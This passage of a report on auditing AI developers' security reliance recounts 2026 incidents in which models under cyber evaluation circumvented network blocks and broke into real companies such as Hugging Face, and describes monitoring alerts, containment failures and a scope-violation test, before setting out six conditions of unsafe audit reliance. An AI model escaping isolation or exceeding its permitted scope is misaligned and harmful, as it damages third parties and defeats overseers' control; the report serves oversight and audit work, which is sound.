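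OpenAI had several warnings before its models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Around May 26, an internal team noticed models accessing the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took a compromised system offline and made some repairs, then resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

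Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI received a further alert on July 19, linked the attack to its models the next day and disclosed this publicly on July 21. This was a quick response to the July alert, but it came 24 days after the alert in June. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

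This was a different kind of failure from the one at Irregular. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one direct attempt to reach the internet, and the models then circumvented them. OpenAI might therefore have passed a simple connection test that Irregular should have failed. To find OpenAI's weakness, an auditor would have had to bring in specialists to attack the isolation as determinedly as the models did, or ask what staff did about each alert.

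The second approach would at least have been practical, because OpenAI held all the alerts and the records of its response. When a developer uses a contractor, an auditor may have to collect this kind of evidence from two companies. Running the tests in-house makes the isolation easier to audit, but one incident can't show whether in-house testing is safer or riskier than hiring a contractor.

### Changes to external testing

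Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is also reading more of the models' actions by hand and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, recheck fictional names before each run, and publish a paper on good practice. Written agreement on the setup most directly addresses the misunderstanding with Anthropic, and it would give an auditor something to compare with the actual settings.

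Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, and announced on August 31 that external testing had resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company planned to change containment and monitoring, set new rules for third-party testers, and move 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. In July, Anthropic had also promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. An auditor should ask whether that work includes testing the vendors' isolation or only sending them a questionnaire.

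In September, Anthropic reported that it had added a deliberately misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise to its tests of new models. The exercise has no solution within the permitted scope, so it can show whether a model will go beyond that scope. The exercise is a useful second safeguard, but developers shouldn't count on it to replace the first. Anthropic admits that its earlier checks gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and that it is still difficult to identify the worst behaviour before release.

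OpenAI said in August that it would review how it identifies high-risk external tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how contractors report incidents. The list is sensible, but it described a planned review rather than new controls.

Google said in its statement only that it had worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing processes. Meta was still investigating when it confirmed its case, according to The News. An auditor of either company would therefore have to first ask what the company now requires of a contractor before handing over a model, then look for a recent test in which someone checked that the contractor had met those requirements.

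## Conditions under which reliance is unsafe

The four developers in the 2026 test incidents learned that a contractor's isolation had failed only after their models had broken into real companies. An auditor needs to spot unsafe reliance before anything goes wrong. Any one of six conditions should stop an auditor from simply accepting another organisation's control or report. No auditing standard lists all six, though several cover some of them. Most large AI developers will probably meet at least one condition, and the auditor then has to do more work or draw a narrower conclusion.

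### The other organisation gains from a favourable conclusion

Compute providers often own part of the developers they supply. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from Anthropic's final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when the shares began trading on November 19, 2026. At the offering price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would therefore cost Amazon about $1.6 billion, far more than any security audit would.

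Anthropic is also a very large customer of Amazon and Google. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic has committed another $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which also bought Anthropic shares.

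OpenAI has similar ties. Microsoft owned 24% of it in September 2026, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Almost 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter ending that month came from OpenAI, which owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions when the quarter ended. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* notes that much of what OpenAI pays Microsoft covers OpenAI's own computing. OpenAI also has a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business and a reported $300 billion arrangement with Oracle, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

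Amazon would lose heavily if someone stole Anthropic's model weights, so it has a good reason to protect them. But if its protection failed, it would also have a reason to keep the failure out of an audit report. The auditor can therefore have some confidence that Amazon is trying to protect the weights, but less that it would disclose a failure.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon may add to this problem. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic can cancel its commitment to Amazon only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement. If the agreement includes security duties, an auditor who found a serious lapse in Amazon's data centres might give Anthropic grounds to cancel a $110 billion contract. Much of the evidence for that finding would come from Amazon's own records.

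Minimum spending commitments also weaken the protection that opposing commercial interests give billing records. Suppose a developer must pay at least $11 billion a year, roughly the annual share of a ten-year, $110 billion commitment, and each chip-hour costs $2. The minimum then covers 5.5 billion chip-hours. If the developer used 5 billion and the provider recorded 4.9 billion, the payment would be the same. Neither company would lose money by leaving the error uncorrected, but the missing 100 million chip-hours would exceed the 69 million needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example.

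A supplier's interests can also conflict with the developer's. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the customers Anthropic wants, so it might gain from a critical finding about Anthropic's own controls. Anthropic's prospectus calls such conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), an earlier draft warned that they could reduce Anthropic's access to computing. A developer worried about this may hesitate to press its supplier for access logs.

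Chip makers aren't neutral either. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, and Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reports that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI. An auditor who relies on a signed statement from an Nvidia chip is therefore relying on a part-owner of both developers. Nvidia could hardly falsify signatures for one customer without risking its whole business, but it can influence how soon the public learns about a flaw in the chip.

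To test for this condition, the auditor can list what each organisation would lose from an unfavourable conclusion, including shares, sales and unpaid bills, and check whether it chooses the evidence or could withhold it. If an organisation would lose a lot and controls the evidence, the auditor should choose which records to examine and compare them with records from a party that has no stake in the conclusion, such as the landlord's door log.

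### The gap in the Illinois rule on financial interests

The Illinois Act addresses only a small part of this problem. Under Section 10(d), as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, a large frontier developer can't retain an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act defines "affiliate" and includes affiliates' revenue in its test for whether a developer is large, but the word doesn't appear in this rule. Read literally, the rule would allow a sister company of the developer to own 30% of the audit firm. A court might treat that stake as an indirect interest of the developer, or might infer that legislators left affiliates out on purpose.

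Adding affiliates to the rule still wouldn't cover most suppliers, because affiliation requires control, and a minority stake isn't enough. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on the board. A firm that earned large fees from Amazon could therefore audit Anthropic's compliance, including its reliance on Amazon's data centres, without obviously breaching the rule.

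The audit report must disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. This disclosure would probably include a team member's Amazon shares, but it is less clear that it would include the firm's fees from Amazon. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before work begins. For an AI audit, those should include relationships with the developer's suppliers and large shareholders.

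The state's ownership records won't help much. Because Anthropic went public before the first disclosure statements are due, it only has to list owners of 50% or more, and neither Amazon nor Google owns close to that much. If it had stayed private, it would have had to list both.

### The evidence reaches the auditor through the party being audited

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. It had claimed that partner companies, mostly in Asia, processed payments for it. It had also claimed that a trustee, first a firm in Singapore and later a lawyer in Manila, held the related money in bank accounts.

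EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that, in auditing the 2016 to 2018 accounts, EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly what the trustee accounts held, and had instead accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money by 2020 said, when asked, that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

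In April 2020, before Wirecard collapsed, KPMG told the company's supervisory board that it could not confirm the partner business was genuine, partly because outside companies had not cooperated. Martin Wambach, an accountant who investigated for the German parliament, concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of possible fraud and had accepted executives' oral assurances on important points. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

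EY argued that Wirecard's fraud involved many people who created false documents to deceive auditors, and that even thorough procedures may not expose such collusion. That is true of many frauds, but the banks' answers in 2020 exposed this one quickly, and the reported facts don't explain why EY could not have asked a bank the same question years earlier.

Even a genuine confirmation can be unsafe to rely on if it comes from a party that doesn't hold the original record. At Parmalat, the letter from the bank was forged. Wirecard's trustee really existed, but its client was Wirecard and it was describing another organisation's records, so an auditor could receive a genuine reply and still learn nothing about the bank account. The same problem arises when an AI developer rents chips through a reseller. The reseller can confirm how many chips it supplied, but the data-centre operator has the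 original record.

For each important document, the auditor should trace who created it, who handled it afterwards and who supplied the address used to request it. If the developer could have written, selected or altered the document, it counts only as the developer's own statement. This includes a usage record that the developer downloads from its cloud account and emails to the auditor, since the developer could delete a cluster from the file. The auditor can instead ask the cloud company to send the record directly to an address the auditor supplies. Similarly, if the developer picks the building and the technician for a site visit, the auditor should ask to see another building and speak to someone else.

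### One failure would disable both the control and the check on it

Suppose a cloud company blocks its technicians from copying model weights and logs every attempt. If one administrator account can change both the block and the log, anyone who takes over that account can copy the weights and delete the record, and the auditor will find nothing wrong in the log.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can make two controls much more likely to fail together. If the block and the log each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time. If one of those five percentage points comes from a takeover of the shared account, which disables both, they fail together about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often.

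Two pieces of audit evidence can both depend on the same company. Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic uses chips that Google designed, as well as Amazon's data centres and chips. When a Google chip runs in a Google data centre, Google designs the chip, runs the machine and keeps the usage record. Even if the chip's signed statement matches the usage record, a dishonest or compromised group of Google administrators might have altered both. With Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centre, a similar attack would probably need access to two companies.

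To find an overlap, the auditor lists everything the control needs, such as login software, administrator accounts, network connections and staff, and then lists everything the check on it needs. Anything on both lists is worth testing by disabling it in a copy of the system that holds no real weights and seeing whether an alarm still sounds. If no alarm sounds, the usual remedy is to send each log entry immediately to storage that the control's operators can't change. Until that is in place, the auditor should count the control and its check as one piece of evidence.

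### The auditor cannot reach the people, premises or working papers

Since 2002, American law has required the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, including foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities did not let it properly inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Investors could read these firms' audit opinions, but the PCAOB couldn't check the work behind them.

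Congress changed the incentives in 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required a ban on trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years (later reduced to two). In December 2021, the PCAOB formally determined that it lacked the access it needed. In August 2022, it signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff.

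After the agreement was signed, the PCAOB tested its access by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for about nine weeks to inspect eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. It withdrew its determination only after these inspections, in December 2022. The results, published in May 2023, showed serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Eight audits are too few to represent the market, and first inspections in a country often have poor results. But nobody relying on those firms' opinions in 2021 could have known about the deficiencies.

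A financial auditor who lacks access must still obtain enough evidence. The IAASB's standard on group audits suggests asking the parent to intervene, using information the parent already holds, or, if the group owns part of the other company, using any access rights in the investment agreement. Such rights rarely help with a compute provider, because the provider tends to own part of the developer and not the reverse. A more promising suggestion is for the audit firm to centrally raise any obstacle that affects several of its audits. A firm that audits three AI developers using the same cloud company could negotiate access once for all three.

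The standard also distinguishes between obstacles the client can't remove, such as a foreign secrecy law, and those the client imposes. If a group's managers block access and the auditor couldn't give any opinion as a result, the auditor has to decline the engagement or leave it, where the law allows. The auditor may also need to reconsider whether to trust the managers' other answers. An auditor shouldn't distrust an AI developer because its cloud company refuses a visit, unless the developer could have waived the confidentiality clause behind the refusal.

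Before accepting the work, the auditor can test access by asking the provider for one technician's door record from a randomly chosen day. This will show whether the record exists, how long it takes to arrive and how much of it the provider removes. In Illinois, the Act exempts auditors' working papers in the state's possession from public records requests, which weakens a provider's possible objection that its records could become public.

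### The system changes faster than the evidence is renewed

Suppose a cloud company changes the access settings of a cluster once every 30 days on average, at random times, and an auditor tests them every 90 days. The chance that the tested settings are still in force is about 37% at 30 days after a test and about 5% at 90 days. On a randomly chosen day, it is 32%. Daily testing would raise that to 98%.

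New sites, like new settings, can make an assurance report out of date. A report that listed every relevant data centre in January could easily be incomplete by June. Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion of financing in instalments that depend on Anthropic reaching computing-capacity milestones, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional chip capacity from Google and other providers, with delivery between 2028 and 2031, the first years of compulsory audits in Illinois.

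The auditor can check for this condition by comparing the provider's change log with the dates of the tests. If an important change happened after the last test, someone has to test again, or the conclusion has to cover only the period up to the change. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, reviewing the system after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and using software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. This division seems sensible because testing everything every day would be wasteful, although the monitoring software is then another control that somebody has to test.

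### The possible loss is too large for the uncertainty a sample leaves

Sampling works when a report's readers can tolerate a few undetected failures. To test this, the auditor multiplies the number of events in the year by the highest failure rate that would still be plausible after a clean sample. In the earlier example, after a clean sample of 60 from 1,000 transfers of model weights, it was still plausible that as many as 49 transfers lacked approval.

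A larger sample doesn't help much unless it covers nearly every transfer. If one transfer in 1,000 is unapproved, the auditor would have to check 950 to have a 95% chance of including it in the sample. It makes more sense to check all 1,000 by computer and search separately for unlogged transfers.

The stakes can also justify more expensive tests. The Illinois Act sets its property-damage threshold for catastrophic risk at $1 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of $1 million, which is about the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. Tests that eliminated that risk could double the audit's cost and still break even, without counting any deaths prevented. The developer may disagree, because it pays for the tests while outsiders would bear much of the loss.

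If testing can't reduce the uncertainty enough, the developer can limit the possible loss, for example by deleting unneeded copies of the weights or splitting an encryption key so that no single company can use it. Otherwise, the auditor has to tell readers how many failures the evidence can't rule out.

### Four ways to respond

When reliance is unsafe, the auditor usually learns the most by testing the control directly or hiring a specialist to test it. Direct testing can resolve a conflict of interest or a gap in dates, but it isn't possible when the provider refuses access.

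A second source can be nearly as good if it is independent. When Amazon owns shares in the developer and supplies the records used as evidence, a report by Amazon's internal auditors adds little. The electricity company's meter readings are less detailed but would add more, because the electricity company has no obvious reason to favour either side.

Narrowing the stated scope is honest if the auditor and the developer agree on it before testing and the report makes it obvious to readers. For example, a conclusion might cover "the developer's own access controls, excluding administrators employed by its cloud provider". It would be dishonest to remove the cloud provider from the scope after its logs revealed a problem. In Illinois, the auditor has little freedom to narrow the scope, because the Act requires an audit of compliance with all of Section 10, which includes the security of unreleased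 weights.

When none of these responses is enough, the auditor has to modify the conclusion. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions in financial audits, the type of modification depends on whether evidence is missing or shows that the accounts are wrong, and on whether the effects of the problem are "pervasive". Effects are pervasive, roughly, if they reach beyond a limited part of the accounts or are fundamental to understanding them.

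| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |
| The evidence shows that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

A qualified opinion is favourable except for a stated matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, and in an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are wrong.

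The standard applies to an AI audit only by analogy. If the auditor is missing two months of guards' records for one of six data centres, and that centre holds only encrypted backups, a qualified conclusion that names the site and the months would be reasonable. If the auditor has no evidence about the people who administer the only cluster holding readable weights, the gap affects the entire claim that nobody copied the weights, and the auditor should withhold a conclusion on that claim. An auditor who finds that those administrators did copy the weights has to report that the claim is false, because withholding a conclusion would understate what the auditor knows.

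Developers will resist disclaimers, and the Illinois Act gives them an extra reason to do so. A developer can face a penalty for failing to have an independent audit, and the Act doesn't specify whether an audit that ends in a disclaimer counts. If the Attorney General decided that it doesn't, auditors would face pressure to issue a weak favourable conclusion instead. It would be better to count the audit as completed and publish the reason for the disclaimer.

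### The case against direct inspection

Inspection can endanger model weights. An auditor who can examine every machine that holds the weights has access that could be used to steal them, and so does anyone who compromises the auditor's laptop. Inspectors may also learn how the developer trains its models or how the cloud company protects other customers. Giving ten audit firms this access could be more dangerous than relying on one slightly out-of-date assurance report.

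Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse records too sensitive to share directly. This may work for large logs, but if the developer supplies and runs the AI system, the evidence again reaches the auditor through the party being audited.

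Another objection to auditing each provider directly is the cost. A developer with three cloud providers might need separate teams, permissions and security checks at each one, and only some of that work would reveal anything new, because each provider's own auditor has probably already tested the shared controls. A provider that refused access to individual auditors would often be protecting its other customers, who never agreed to let outsiders near their data.

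A developer may be able to prevent a refusal by insisting, before it signs a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, that its auditor be allowed to test the administrators of its own clusters. Once the developer has committed to a minimum payment it can't cancel, the provider has much less reason to agree. A small developer may never have that bargaining power, so its auditor will often have to rely on a standard report.

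These objections are good reasons to inspect rarely, but if a provider refuses an inspection, even for good reasons, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the provider's technicians copied the weights. The auditor should therefore limit direct tests to the few places where someone could read the weights and no independent record exists, use reports for shared controls, and state a weaker conclusion wherever neither is available.

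Applying the six conditions mechanically would rule out almost all reliance, because suppliers' stakes in developers and rapid changes are normal in this industry. Auditors can usually manage these two conditions with a second source of evidence and more frequent tests. Lack of access to the only cluster that holds readable weights is much harder to work around and is the most likely reason for a qualified or withheld conclusion.

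| Condition | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The other organisation gains from a favourable conclusion | List what it would lose from an unfavourable one, and ask whether it chooses or could withhold the evidence | Choose the records independently and compare them with a source that has no stake |
| The evidence reaches the auditor through the party being audited | Trace who created, handled and sent each document, and who supplied the address | Get it directly from whoever holds the original record; otherwise report it as the developer's statement |
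| One failure would disable both the control and the check on it | List what each needs to work, then disable anything they share in a safe copy of the system | Move the check out of the operators' reach; until then, count the two as one piece of evidence |
| The auditor cannot reach the people, premises or working papers | Request one specific record before accepting the work | Ask the parent or provider to remove the obstacle, or use another source; otherwise qualify or withhold the conclusion |
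| The system changes faster than the evidence is renewed | Compare the change log and list of sites with the dates and places of the tests | Test again after important changes, automate frequent tests, or end the conclusion at the date of the change |
| The possible loss is too large for the uncertainty a sample leaves | Multiply the highest plausible failure rate by the number of events, and ask whether readers could accept that many failures | Check every item, look for unrecorded ones, and remove unnecessary copies; otherwise state the remaining uncertainty or withhold the conclusion |
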